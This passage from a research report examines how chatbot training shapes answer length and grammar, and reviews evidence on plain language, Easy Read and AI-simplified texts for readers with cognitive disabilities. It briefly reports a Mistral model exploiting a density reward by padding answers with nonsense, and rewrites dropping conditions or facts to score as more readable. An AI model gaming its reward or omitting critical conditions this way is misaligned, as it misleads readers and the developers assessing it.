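- The other thirteen don't measure the effect of the fix on quality, or don't separate it from the effect of other changes.

None of the 30 measured how confident the trained chatbot's answers had become. Many of the fixes may well have worked, but the published evidence can't show whether they did. GR3's scores and lengths don't settle that question either.

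### The grammar of dense answers

Pressure to save words can also change how a chatbot builds its sentences. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes a compressed style of English nicknamed "Claudish" after Anthropic's Claude, although other AI coding agents use it too. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the university, built a translator to help readers with it.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted six kinds of feature that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. The examples come from the AI answers they collected.

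| Feature | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "verified red against the original" | The reader can't predict the next word. ("Red" is programmers' slang for a failed test.) |
| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to hold "guitar" in mind for eight words before reaching its verb. |
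| Object relative clauses, especially without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks where the clause starts. |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a word that is normally a noun. |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "the worksheet hoped to teach" | The verb normally needs a person or an animal. |

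Most of these save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "the job you hate" is one word shorter than "the job that you hate". All are possible in good English, and a practised reader would hardly notice a single one. The concern is how often they appear, and that one sentence can contain several.

The study covered nine leading or nearly leading models from the Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi families, and five smaller open models. Most of the models chatted with a simulated user about ten everyday topics, such as getting a dog or moving to a new city. The nine larger models also fixed bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote essays on topics set for American school students. For comparison, the team used film and television subtitles, posts from the question site Stack Exchange, and 2,934 of the students' best essays.

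All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. Most also put more distance between grammatically linked words and used more stacked nouns, and in conversation they used more object relative clauses without "that".

These comparisons are somewhat uneven. The findings about rare sequences and inanimate subjects rest on the essays, because the team had no human figures for them in chat or coding. Film dialogue is also a poor match for advice about renting a home, which would need more complicated sentences no matter who wrote it.

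The other comparison doesn't require matching human text. Clark and colleagues used machine translation to turn each AI sentence into Japanese and back into English. The result has roughly the same meaning but uses more ordinary words, so if a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model probably used it where a more common wording was available. The larger models' translated text generally had fewer rare sequences, nouns used as verbs, lifeless subjects of this kind and object relatives without "that". It had more object relatives with "that", which suggests that the models had been leaving out the optional word.

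Machine translation tends to make any text more ordinary, which could explain some of the change but probably not all of it, because the same procedure changed the text of the small Llama models much less. Olmo's developers have released versions from different stages of training. The effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again in the version trained to reason, where they were as large as in the leading models.

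A leading model can become less dense from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on density than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The study doesn't identify what Anthropic changed.

Clark and colleagues counted features of the answers but did not measure reading speed or comprehension, and they analyzed only English. Earlier experiments support each feature's link to difficulty, but we can't tell from the counts how much harder a whole answer becomes, or for which readers. A long dependency is probably harder for a person with aphasia or a weak working memory than for the practised readers who usually take part in such experiments.

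### How a penalty can change a model's grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense style comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct and nobody has to understand the text. Models also have limited room to work in, so saving words helps them. Preference training pushes the other way, as the previous section explained, but a model can learn to include a great deal and still pack each sentence tightly, making its answers both too long and too dense.

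The team couldn't observe the training of leading models, so they tested whether the mechanism could occur in a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. Many events could be described in two ways that differed by a single token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Both counted as correct. The reward was 1 for a correct sentence in the right format and 0 otherwise, minus λ for each token.

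For two correct wordings, theory predicts where the training should end up:

log-odds of the shorter wording = log-odds before training + λ × tokens saved / β

Suppose a model starts by using each of two wordings half the time, and β is 0.04, as in the experiment. If the shorter wording saves one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token should raise its share to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 should raise it to 92%. If β is 0, nothing keeps the model close to its original behavior, so the preference for the shorter wording can keep growing as long as training continues.

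With β at 0.04, the share of shorter wordings rose gradually with the penalty. With β at 0, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions it had practised, at every penalty above zero. Without a penalty, it had no stable preference, and the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across training runs.

The habit also spread to similar phrases that were never part of the training, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". It spread less to unrelated choices. Only one of the four the team tested shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only with β at 0. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone asking for terse writing. It is still a hypothesis that length penalties made the leading models dense, since those models are far larger, their training is mostly secret, and the small model's new habit was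 mainly about one optional word.

### Rewarding an even flow of information

People are more likely to include an optional "that", even though it makes the sentence longer, when the words after it would otherwise be surprising. Under the uniform information density hypothesis, this is because speakers prefer the wording that spreads information more evenly when grammar allows a choice. *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling* (2021) describes this as avoiding peaks and troughs. The amount of information in a word is its surprisal, the measure that best predicted reading effort in the eye-movement study described earlier.

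Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, give the example "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy". After "My boss confirmed", their model gave "we" a probability of 0.05% and "that" a probability of 50%. Including "that" prepares the reader for a clause. In "My boss thinks I am absolutely crazy", "I" had a probability of 63%, so "that" would add little.

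They built this idea into preference training. For every three tokens in a row, with surprisals s₁, s₂ and s₃, they calculated

unevenness = |s₁ + s₃ − 2s₂|

Three tokens with surprisals of 2, 9 and 2 have a local unevenness of 14 because the middle token is a sudden peak, while surprisals of 2, 3 and 4 give 0 because the rise is steady. The method trains a model so that preferred answers have less local unevenness than rejected ones. It also favors variation across the whole answer, since a greeting carries less information than an explanation.

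The effect was small. On benchmarks with AI judges, the method did about as well as SimPO, a similar method without the measure of evenness. The team also took 4,748 sentences from telephone conversations and checked whether each model preferred the version, with or without "that", in which the information was more even. It did in 21.5% of the sentences with the new method, 20.2% with SimPO and 17.8% before either kind of training. In nearly all the mistakes, the model kept a "that" which was unnecessary by the measure, and this adds only one short word for the reader.

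In another version, Li and Xu rewarded a Mistral model only for keeping density even across the whole answer, and its answers became almost five times as long as before training. They think the model was exploiting length, since a long stretch of nonsense can lower the variation in density. Rewarding uneven density instead cut the answers to about half their original length. A measure taken from the psychology of reading can therefore be as easy to exploit as a word count if no reader is involved.

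### What a target for comprehension would need

A better target would start with what readers can do after reading. For the soup answers, a developer could time people as they read, then ask them which tubs to use and how soon the soup must go into the fridge. The plain answer should do well. The dense one might leave some people unsure about the tubs, and the padded one would take everyone longer to read. Neither a word count nor a measure of evenness can detect both problems.

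The readers would have to include people with cognitive disabilities, people with low literacy and people who are tired, with separate results for each group. Otherwise the target would reward whatever suits the average reader, as pooled ratings do now. Testing people on every answer would be too slow for training, so developers would need a model that predicts how each group would do. They would also need to keep checking its predictions against results from new readers, because training will push the chatbot towards answers that the model wrongly predicts people will understand.

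Comprehension can't be the whole target, since a wrong answer may be easy to understand. GR3's multiplication suggests one way to combine comprehension with correctness. If the reward were correctness multiplied by the share of the important points that readers understood, a clear but wrong answer would earn nothing. The important points would have to include conditions and real doubts, because a penalty on length favors the dangerous answer "You can take these together" over "You can take these together unless you have kidney disease".

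Developers would then need to examine what the trained chatbot writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a fix with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A test of brevity training should also report missing conditions and the features of dense grammar that Clark and colleagues counted. Even a good result would rule out harm only in the features measured, which is a reason to let readers report other problems.

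## How well do plain language and Easy Read work?

Long before chatbots existed, people were rewriting documents for readers who found them difficult, and researchers have tested some of the rewritten versions. The two main formats, plain language and Easy Read, have different origins and serve different readers.

Plain language grew out of campaigns for clearer official writing and is meant for the whole public. Meltzer, Barnes and Wehbe (2025), in *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?*, describe its main features as everyday words, active sentences and short paragraphs, with no jargon and no pictures. Easy Read is mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. It became prominent in the late 20th century through self-advocacy groups, in which disabled people speak up for themselves. Its rules also cover page layout. Kirklees Council, a British local authority, tells writers in its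 guide *Easy read* to use 14- or 16-point type, wide line spacing, and pictures to the left of the words. The charity MacIntyre, in *Easy read is a way of sharing information*, adds that writers should explain any hard word they must use.

Here is part of an invented hospital letter in plain language:

> Your operation is at 2 pm on Monday. Do not eat anything for six hours before it. You can drink water until two hours before it. If you take medicines every day, ask the nurse which ones to take that morning.

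An Easy Read version might look like this, with descriptions in place of the pictures:

| Picture | Words |
|---|---|
| A calendar and a clock | Your operation is on Monday at 2 in the afternoon. |
| A doctor in a mask | An operation is when doctors repair part of your body. |
| A plate of food, crossed out | On Monday, do not eat after 8 in the morning. |
| A glass of water | You can drink water until 12 noon. Then stop drinking. |
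| A box of tablets | Do you take medicines every day? Ask the nurse which ones to take on Monday morning. |

The Easy Read version is longer, at 56 words against 41. It explains what an operation is, and it gives the actual times, so the patient doesn't have to count back from 2 pm. A leaflet for all patients can't give those times because they depend on when each operation is, but a chatbot could if it asked the patient for the time of the operation.

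Texts labelled "Easy Read" vary widely in difficulty. Meltzer and colleagues interviewed 12 Australian organisations that produce them. A few wrote at the level of school Grades 1 to 2 so that people could read alone or with very little explanation. More wrote at Grades 6 to 9 because they expected a supporter to sit with the reader. Guidance on pictures also conflicts. *Visual support in easy language* (González-Sordé, Soler-Vilageliu and colleagues, 2025) cites one British guide that puts pictures on the left of the text and another that puts them on the right.

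### Standards and legal duties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its plain language standard, ISO 24495-1, in 2023. Its four principles are that readers get what they need, can easily find it, easily understand it and easily use it. So a text is judged by whether its intended readers can do these things, whatever its readability score. The standard treats Easy Read as separate from plain language. Another ISO document from the same year covers "Easy Language", a broader name for formats like Easy Read, and extends it to anyone who has trouble understanding what they read.

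The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* in 2021. It advises designers to use clear words and short blocks of text, summarise long documents, avoid relying on the user's memory and let people adapt content to their needs. The advice is optional. W3C's formal accessibility guidelines do say that text that takes more than a lower secondary education to read should come with a simpler version or other support, but this rule belongs to the strictest of three levels, which laws rarely require.

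The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states that have joined it to take measures to give disabled people equal access to information and communications, including the internet (Article 9). They must also provide information for the general public in accessible formats, promptly and at no extra cost, and urge private companies to make their own information accessible (Article 21). The convention doesn't directly bind the companies that run chatbots, though national laws may. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and the Accessible Information Standard applies to public health and social care in England. The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 covers federal agencies.

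None of this settles whether the formats work. A hospital can hand out an Easy Read leaflet without checking that anyone understands it.

### Trials with general readers

The largest of these trials suggests that shorter words and sentences do little by themselves. In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) gave 2,235 Australian adults information about sciatica and knee arthritis at one of four reading levels, from US Grade 8 to Grade 14 (university level). They kept the content and length the same and changed the layout as little as possible. Average scores on a 14-point knowledge test ranged from 8.9 to 9.1 and didn't differ significantly between groups. People didn't find the Grade 8 version significantly easier to read either.

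About 28% of participants had low health literacy, which the team measured with questions about a made-up medicine label. These participants scored about 2.1 points lower than people with high health literacy, and an easier reading level didn't narrow that gap. But few participants had left school early, and nobody read a text below Grade 8, so the trial can't rule out a benefit from much simpler writing.

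Rewriting a document more thoroughly can help. Mac and colleagues cite several studies in which people understood simplified consent forms or health leaflets better than the originals. One consent form had new diagrams and tables as well as simpler wording, and one vaccine leaflet was much shorter and had pictures, so it is hard to tell which changes helped. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review, describes a study in which readers of a plain-language summary answered more questions correctly, whatever their education. The review gives a p-value below 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how large the benefit was.

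Other thorough rewrites did not clearly improve understanding. In March 2020, *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* compared the official seven-page COVID-19 guidance with a three-page version that had a summary box and numbered points. The 1,845 participants answered six questions, and the average number correct was 4.27 with the original, 4.20 with the short version, and 4.13 with a short version that included pictograms. A trial by Stallwood and colleagues of COVID-19 advice for young people also found no significant difference, although scores were slightly higher with plain language, according to *Plain Language Formatting of Health Advice Messages and Accessibility and Understanding*. Some participants may already have known the answers because the pandemic was in the news.

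The three-page version still has an advantage, because people understood about as much from less than half the pages. For someone who tires quickly, that could decide whether they finish. The trial measured only what people understood, not how much effort it took them.

The grammar of a legal text seems to matter more to readers' understanding than the difficulty of its ideas. In 2022, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson reported that people understood and remembered contract extracts less well when the extracts had features such as rare jargon and clauses inside other clauses. The clauses inside clauses harmed memory most, and they create the long dependencies described earlier, which strain working memory. The participants were general readers, so how much simpler writing helps people with cognitive disabilities remains unknown.

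### Trials of Easy Read

For Easy Read the evidence is much thinner. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of Easy Read health information, 26 of them from the UK. The median study included seven people with intellectual disabilities, and the median score for research quality was 51%. Most studies asked people what they thought of the materials, and only four tested understanding in an experiment:

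- In a small study by Rowlands, people gave more correct answers after using Easy Read alone, and scored higher still with someone to help.
- In a pilot study by Dam and colleagues, people who had help answered every question correctly, but nobody had tested what they knew beforehand.
- In a randomised study from 2018, knowledge and skills improved, and the gain in knowledge lasted six months. Supporters helped during and after the sessions, so the materials may not deserve all the credit.
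- A randomised trial by Buell and colleagues found no significant benefit.

*An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell and colleagues, 2019) is the most informative of the four, because it varied the wording and the help separately. Buell and colleagues recruited 60 adults with intellectual disabilities and wrote two texts about healthy eating, one modelled on the simplest and the other on the most complex of about 40 Easy Read documents from England's Department of Health. The simple text was at US Grade 4 (ages eight to nine) and the complex one at Grade 14. Both were about 280 words, with the same layout and, as far as possible, the same pictures.

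A researcher also helped some participants by following a script to summarise the topic, clarify each point, give an example question and make a prediction from the text. Everyone then answered eight questions worth up to 28 points. Some questions tested recall, while others required people to apply what they had read, for example by choosing foods for someone with a broken arm.

Neither the simpler wording nor the help made a significant difference to participants' scores, but their vocabulary accounted for 47% of the variation. After adjusting for vocabulary, people given the simple text and help did better than people given the complex text and help. This may mean that explanation works better when the text is already simple, but the result comes from one of several comparisons in a small trial.

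The study compared two Easy Read texts, rather than Easy Read with ordinary writing. The participants' average reading age was about seven, so even the simple text was too hard for many of them.

*Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016), an earlier review of 42 papers, reached a similar conclusion. Of the seven studies that compared how well people understood adapted and unadapted texts, only one found that people understood the adapted version better. Clinicians who had made their own materials were overwhelmingly positive about them. People with intellectual disabilities who judged materials made elsewhere often appreciated the effort, but also complained of confusing pictures and too much information.

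The evidence on pictures is also mixed. Hurtado, Jones and Burniston (2014), in *Is Easy Read information really easier to read?*, found that people with intellectual disabilities knew more after using an Easy Read leaflet than before. But pictures with text worked no better than pictures alone, and an ordinary leaflet might also have taught them something. González-Sordé and colleagues tested 52 adults, half of them with intellectual disabilities, and found that neither photographs nor illustrations improved understanding. Some earlier studies found a benefit, including one of texts with symbols, so the kind of picture and how it relates to the words may matter.

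### Why weak evidence is not evidence of no effect

A trial can fail to find a benefit because there is none or because the trial was too small to detect it. The range of effects that fit the results helps to tell these apart. In Buell and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for simpler wording ran from about 1 point worse to 4.3 points better, out of 28. The trial therefore can't rule out a gain of 4 points, which would be well worth having.

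The team planned the trial to detect a very large effect, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two texts. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, which would still be respectable, a trial with 30 people reading each text would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 people per text, more than the whole trial had. A study with seven participants would have almost no chance of detecting such an effect.

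Mac and colleagues' trial provides good evidence that changing the reading level alone did very little for its readers. The 95% interval for the effect of moving from Grade 14 to Grade 8 ran from a loss of 0.19 points to a gain of 0.35, out of 14. Even the top of that range is only about 0.13 of a standard deviation. By contrast, the effect of Easy Read on people with intellectual disabilities is still largely unknown.

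Poorly made materials are another reason for caution, because a better document might help where a poor one fails. Wilson and colleagues report that Easy Read documents had an average reading age of 13 to 14 in several analyses, compared with a recommended age of eight. Some were at university level. Of the 21 papers that described how people produced the materials, nine mentioned no guidance.

Chinn and Homeyard suspect that disappointing Easy Read projects are less likely to be published, which would make Easy Read look more effective in the published accounts than it is.

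### Going through a text with someone

People with intellectual disabilities often value having someone go through a text with them as much as the text itself, and sometimes more. In 16 of the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people found this help useful. In three, they said that the written material wasn't enough without someone to talk it through. Helpers explained abstract words, gave concrete examples, showed people what to do, repeated points and encouraged questions.

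There is less evidence that help improves understanding. It made no significant difference in Buell's trial, and in Rowlands's study it lowered scores in 17% of cases. Helpers can also add their own opinions or skip parts they find upsetting.

Buell and colleagues suggest that their script may have failed because it didn't connect the information to each person's life. The script was also mostly one-way. Participants could ask questions but rarely did, which surprised the researchers. In an earlier study, repeated, shared discussion of a text did improve comprehension. This matters for chatbots, which usually explain more only when the user asks, because the readers who most need an explanation may never ask.

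### Why people value Easy Read

A format can be useful even if it doesn't raise test scores. In the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people said that Easy Read made them more confident and helped them take part in decisions about their care. *How do Australian mental health services use easy read* describes how simple text and pictures gave people a shared vocabulary with the professionals and supporters around them. One woman managed her medication with instructions written for her, particularly when travelling abroad. Staff also thought Easy Read showed that they expected to include the person in the conversation.

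Self-advocates told researchers that making Easy Read materials gave them a social role, stronger relationships and more self-esteem. But participants in one study said that some Easy Read materials belonged "in the bin".

A chatbot would provide only some of these benefits. It could tailor medication instructions to one person, but if it words its answer differently each time, the person and their nurse won't have the same page to refer to. Disabled people also have no role in writing an automatic answer.

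### What disability organisations look for

Experienced writers of plain language care about qualities that readability scores miss. Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Readability Metrics*, interviewed 11 staff at three US disability organisations that write for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. They also used 28 measures to compare 33 documents that four organisations had rewritten, many about laws and policies, with the originals.

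The rewriting lowered the average reading level from Grade 14.7 to Grade 10.2. Published guidelines set targets between Grades 3 and 8, but only ten of the documents reached Grade 8 and only one reached Grade 6. The staff still considered their documents successful and said readers had told them the documents were helpful.

To find out what the staff were looking for, the team asked five of them to review AI-written drafts of 12 documents. Their concerns fell into four groups:

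| Concern | Drafts affected | What the staff wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 11 of 12 | An explanation of terms such as "federal appropriation" |
| Changes in meaning | 5 of 12 | The same legal or policy content as the original |
| Unsuitable structure | 4 of 12 | The layout their readers were used to, such as a simple list without headings |
| Missing information | 3 of 12 | Every item in a list, instead of "and more" |

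As with the medical summary described earlier, explaining a long term does not improve a text's score on a readability formula, but leaving out information can. For example, replacing the last three items of a list with "and more" shortens the sentence and raises the score, even if one of those items is the benefit the reader could claim.

A plain-language rewrite can easily lose something important. The team's own plain-language summary, *Organizational Plain Language Priorities* (2026), reports that no score was high for every example document, but leaves out that the experts thought these documents met their readers' needs.

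That judgement also needs testing, since Kumar and colleagues studied the people who write the documents, not their readers. One organisation's documents averaged Grade 13.3 and 21 words per sentence. Even with every long word explained, a 21-word sentence would be hard for many adults in Buell's trial. Some readers who praised these documents may have had help with them, or may have valued them without understanding every part.

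The staff put completeness ahead of brevity because their readers need the information to understand their rights. But a complete list with a definition for every item can be more than someone can take in at once. The organisations have to publish one version for everybody, whereas a chatbot can give a person the items that apply to them and keep the rest available, provided it knows which ones apply.

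## Do texts simplified by AI help readers, and what do they lose?

Most documents never get a plain-language version, because a person has had to write each one. A language model can rewrite a page in seconds. In trials, people usually understood the rewritten text somewhat better, but most of them could already read well, and some of the rewrites changed what the original said.

### Google's trial

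The largest trial comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 adults short texts on one of six subjects, such as law, finance or biomedical research. A version of Google's Gemini had simplified each of the 31 texts. The team randomly assigned people to six groups: two read the originals, two read the rewrites and two read both. Only one group in each pair could look back at the text while answering questions. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each text, each with five options, from the original without seeing the rewrite.

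People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the rewrites, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who couldn't look back scored up to 9 points lower, but they still did about 4 points better with the rewrites. Guessing would score 20%. Even with the rewrites, people missed more than half the questions. Some may have rushed, since they were taking a paid survey about texts they hadn't chosen.

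The gain was much larger for biomedical texts, at 14.6 points overall and 38 points on one question about a lung disease. The original text for that question described "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the rewrite described damage to the lung tissue and widespread scarring. The rewrite was longer, at 115 words against 90, because it explained the terms it kept. These rewrites may have helped when the Australian trial of reading levels found no benefit because the originals were extracts from research papers, full of words most people have never seen, whereas the Australian texts were already meant for patients.

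The gain was 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computing, and 3.5 in law. The overall gain was 3.9, so the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have averaged a loss of about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Readers' confidence in their answers still rose in both. Across all subjects, confidence rose by 0.24 and ease by 0.33 on five-point scales. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

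The trial included only people who were native English speakers or used English as their primary language, and who had no background in the subject. Two-thirds of them said they were extremely confident in understanding complex English, and at most 3% had not finished high school. The published description of the participants doesn't mention disability. Google was testing its own system, with texts and questions that its researchers chose. Random assignment and the way the researchers wrote the questions guard against some of the bias this could cause, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

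### How Google weighed ease against fidelity

Fidelity is how far a simplified text keeps the facts, conditions and emphasis of the original. To find a good prompt for its system, the team had Gemini rewrite 123 practice texts, which averaged 62 words. One Gemini model rated how readable each text was, from 1 to 10. Another split the original into separate claims, looked for each claim in the rewrite, and gave points for errors:

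| Error in the rewrite | Points |
|---|---|
| Adds something false | 4 |
| Makes a claim false | 4 |
| Changes a claim significantly | 3 |
| Leaves out a whole claim | 2 |
| Loses nuance or connotation | 2 |
| Makes a claim less specific | 1 |
| Changes a claim slightly | 1 |
| Adds something off topic | 1 |

Each prompt then got a score:

score = average readability rating − average error points / 10

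A Gemini model revised the prompt again and again, for 824 rounds, and the researchers chose the final version from the best scorers.

Suppose one prompt produces rewrites with a readability rating of 7 that each leave out one claim and add one falsehood. Its score is 7 − (2 + 4)/10, or 6.4, which is higher than the 6.0 given to a prompt whose rewrites have no errors but a rating of 6. A rewrite could omit all eight claims of an eight-claim text and lose just 1.6 points. The deduction depends on the kind of error and not on its consequences, so leaving out a drug warning loses as many points as leaving out the year a drug went on sale.

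The formula gives errors very little weight, but that doesn't mean Google's final prompt produces many falsehoods. The formula still scores the more faithful of two equally readable rewrites higher, and the team aimed to lose as little as possible. The researchers chose the error weights by judgement and divided by 10 to bring the errors into a similar range to the readability ratings. A different divisor could have led to a different prompt.

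Adding the two measures together also hides which of them improved. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024), which scored simplicity and meaning separately, found that models tended to do well on one but seldom on both. A developer could instead reject any rewrite that adds a falsehood or drops a condition, then pick the most readable of the rest, which in the example above would be the faithful rewrite.

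### Patients reading their own medical reports

Medical reports are a good test because doctors write them for other doctors, but patients can increasingly read them online. For *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (2026), Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues recruited 576 patients without medical training at a German university hospital. Each patient read one of five documents, such as an MRI report or a discharge summary, either in the original or as simplified by ChatGPT. Patients who read the simplified MRI report answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for those who read the original.

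That gain is far bigger than Google's overall result, though close to the gains on its hardest biomedical questions. The team had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times, compared every version with a checklist of the medical content, and found nothing missing. They then gave patients one version of each document. Patients who paste a report into a chatbot at home don't have such a checklist, and five documents are too few to show how often a rewrite goes wrong.

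*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review, pooled 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the originals at 2.16 out of 5 and of the rewrites at 4.04. The review also gives a better idea of the error rate. In studies that counted errors, 7.2% of the rewrites contained one, and 0.9% contained a clinically important one, though the second figure rests on only two studies. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 100,000 rewritten reports a year would include a clinically important error in about 900 of them.

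Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Doctors rated GPT-4's rewrites as more accurate than GPT-3.5's (4.77 out of 5, against 4.09), so current models probably make fewer mistakes. The rewrites were often longer than the originals because they added definitions and analogies. Alabed and colleagues warn that this could overload patients, and that a patient who feels well informed may not have understood the report.

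### Readers with intellectual disabilities

Much less evidence comes from the people for whom simplified texts matter most. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 without to read 12 German texts on a tablet. Every participant read some original texts, some simplified by experts, and some simplified by a language model. The model, a version of mBART, was far weaker than today's chatbots.

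The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the others answered 92.8% correctly. The originals were hardest for the participants with disabilities and the experts' versions were easiest, but the differences were small and uncertain. These participants rated the machine's versions as slightly easier than the originals, though those versions helped their understanding only modestly at best. The participants without disabilities clearly understood the experts' versions better, while the machine's versions seemed slightly harder for them than the originals.

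The system had deleted the information readers needed to answer nine of the 48 questions. The researchers removed those questions from its results, because "information does not appear in the text" had become the right answer and counting it could have inflated the system's score. The remaining scores therefore leave out one of the system's worst faults, which would still affect anyone who needed a deleted fact in daily life.

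Some participants with intellectual disabilities moved through a text at thousands of words per minute, which means they skipped or skimmed it. More encouragingly, they tended to go through both simplified versions more slowly than the originals. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the machine's versions, which looked like the simplified texts these readers knew, helped keep them reading.

Newer systems do better. *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German* (Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and capito.ai, a commercial service. Experts gave both systems' output good ratings, but only GPT-4o's rewrites improved readers' comprehension. The groups of readers also differed substantially in what they understood and how they saw the texts, so an average across groups would be misleading.

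*MTCAI* (2026) describes a tool that simplifies the summaries patients receive after a medical visit. It follows guidelines for people who read below a third-grade level, and its output scored at about a second-grade reading level, much simpler than most of the Easy Read material described earlier. Five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities compared the simplified summaries with the originals. All five preferred the simplified versions, understood them better and said they would be willing to read such documents on their own. Five people are too few to show how much others would benefit.

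Another approach is to change the model's training. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2026) showed people with intellectual disabilities pairs of simplified texts, asked which they preferred, and used direct preference optimization to train models on their choices. This includes readers who are rare among the usual raters, though Säuberli's results suggest that people can find a text easier without understanding it much better.

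### What the rewrites lost

Google published its rewrites, so anyone can compare them with the originals. These are some of the changes:

| What changed | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | A "9% overall response rate" for a cancer treatment in solid tumors | "only a 9% success rate overall" |
| A fact | A lung disease is "increasingly recognized" | It is "becoming more common" |
| Certainty | Changes in metabolism "lead to" changes in the liver | They "can lead to" them |
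| Emphasis | Tenants who break a contract "suffer the full legal and financial consequences" | They "face legal and financial problems" |
| A technical term | A legal rule may affect "substantive rights" | It can affect "important rights" |

Omitting the condition could badly mislead a patient. The treatment, CAR T-cell therapy, uses a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The 9% applies to solid tumors in the original but seems to apply to the therapy as a whole in the rewrite, so someone with leukemia could conclude that the therapy almost never works. The word "success" also suggests a cure, whereas "response" usually means that a tumor has shrunk.

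The lung disease text produced the 38-point gain. Besides the change in the table, its rewrite turned "a lack of specific treatment options" into "limited treatment options", which might give a patient false hope. None of the questions about the lung disease or the cancer treatment covered these points. A comprehension test can therefore show a large benefit from a text that also misinforms readers, unless researchers write questions about the details that simplification tends to lose.

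Simple wording can also hide that a word has several meanings. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) examines this effect in definitions by language models. For example, someone who asks what a "charge" is might learn only about prices, when the letter they are reading is about a crime.

Technical feedback is especially easy to distort. Hema Thakur, who trains researchers and editors, describes a small test of GPT-4 in *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025). She tried two prompts on ten reviewer comments about finance papers. She asked for plain language in one prompt and mentioned cognitive accessibility in the other, and ran each prompt twice.

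GPT-4 turned "bounded rationality" into "limited thinking ability". The term refers to decisions people make with too little time or information, so the rewrite is wrong and could insult a reader with a cognitive disability. GPT-4 also changed a comment recommending a method for finding out why markets react to announcements into one about how fast and how strongly they react. Results also varied between runs. "Sensitivity analysis" stayed unexplained in one version and became "double-checking your methods" in another. Mentioning accessibility in the prompt didn't reliably help.

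One reader of Thakur's article objected that GPT-4 had done what Thakur asked, because losing detail is the point of simplifying. Thakur agreed that some loss is inevitable, but said that in technical fields a small loss can have large consequences. Her example supports both views. GPT-4 explained "endogeneity", a statistical problem, as "hidden effects". Thakur's alternative, that something in the model "affects both the cause and the outcome", is much better, but it leaves out the case where the outcome affects the supposed cause, which is also endogeneity.

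Even an expert's version loses something, so it makes more sense to ask whether the loss would change what the reader does. A researcher who reads "hidden effects" might look for missing data and never consider that family background affects both education and income. By that standard, Thakur's complaint is fair. Her evidence is limited, though, because she judged the rewrites herself, did not test them on readers with disabilities, and used a model that is now several generations old.

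### Asking for a fifth-grade answer

Many health organisations recommend writing for patients at about a sixth-grade level or below, and a user can ask a chatbot to do so. Shafau, Wahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Adherence to Targeted 5th-Grade Readability Standards*, put 12 questions about diabetes, cancer and heart disease to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Without instructions about reading level, each chatbot's answers averaged between Grade 11.5 and Grade 12 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. When the researchers asked for a fifth-grade level (ages 10 to 11), the averages fell to between 5.3 and 7.7.

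So the request works, although not every chatbot reaches the target. But the study measured only readability, and a model can lower its grade in good and bad ways. The formula is:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here are three ways to give the advice about medicines from earlier:

| Advice | Grade |
|---|---|
| You can take these together unless you have kidney disease. | 6.0 |
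| You can take these together. | 2.9 |
| You can take these together. Do not do this if you have kidney disease. | 2.3 |

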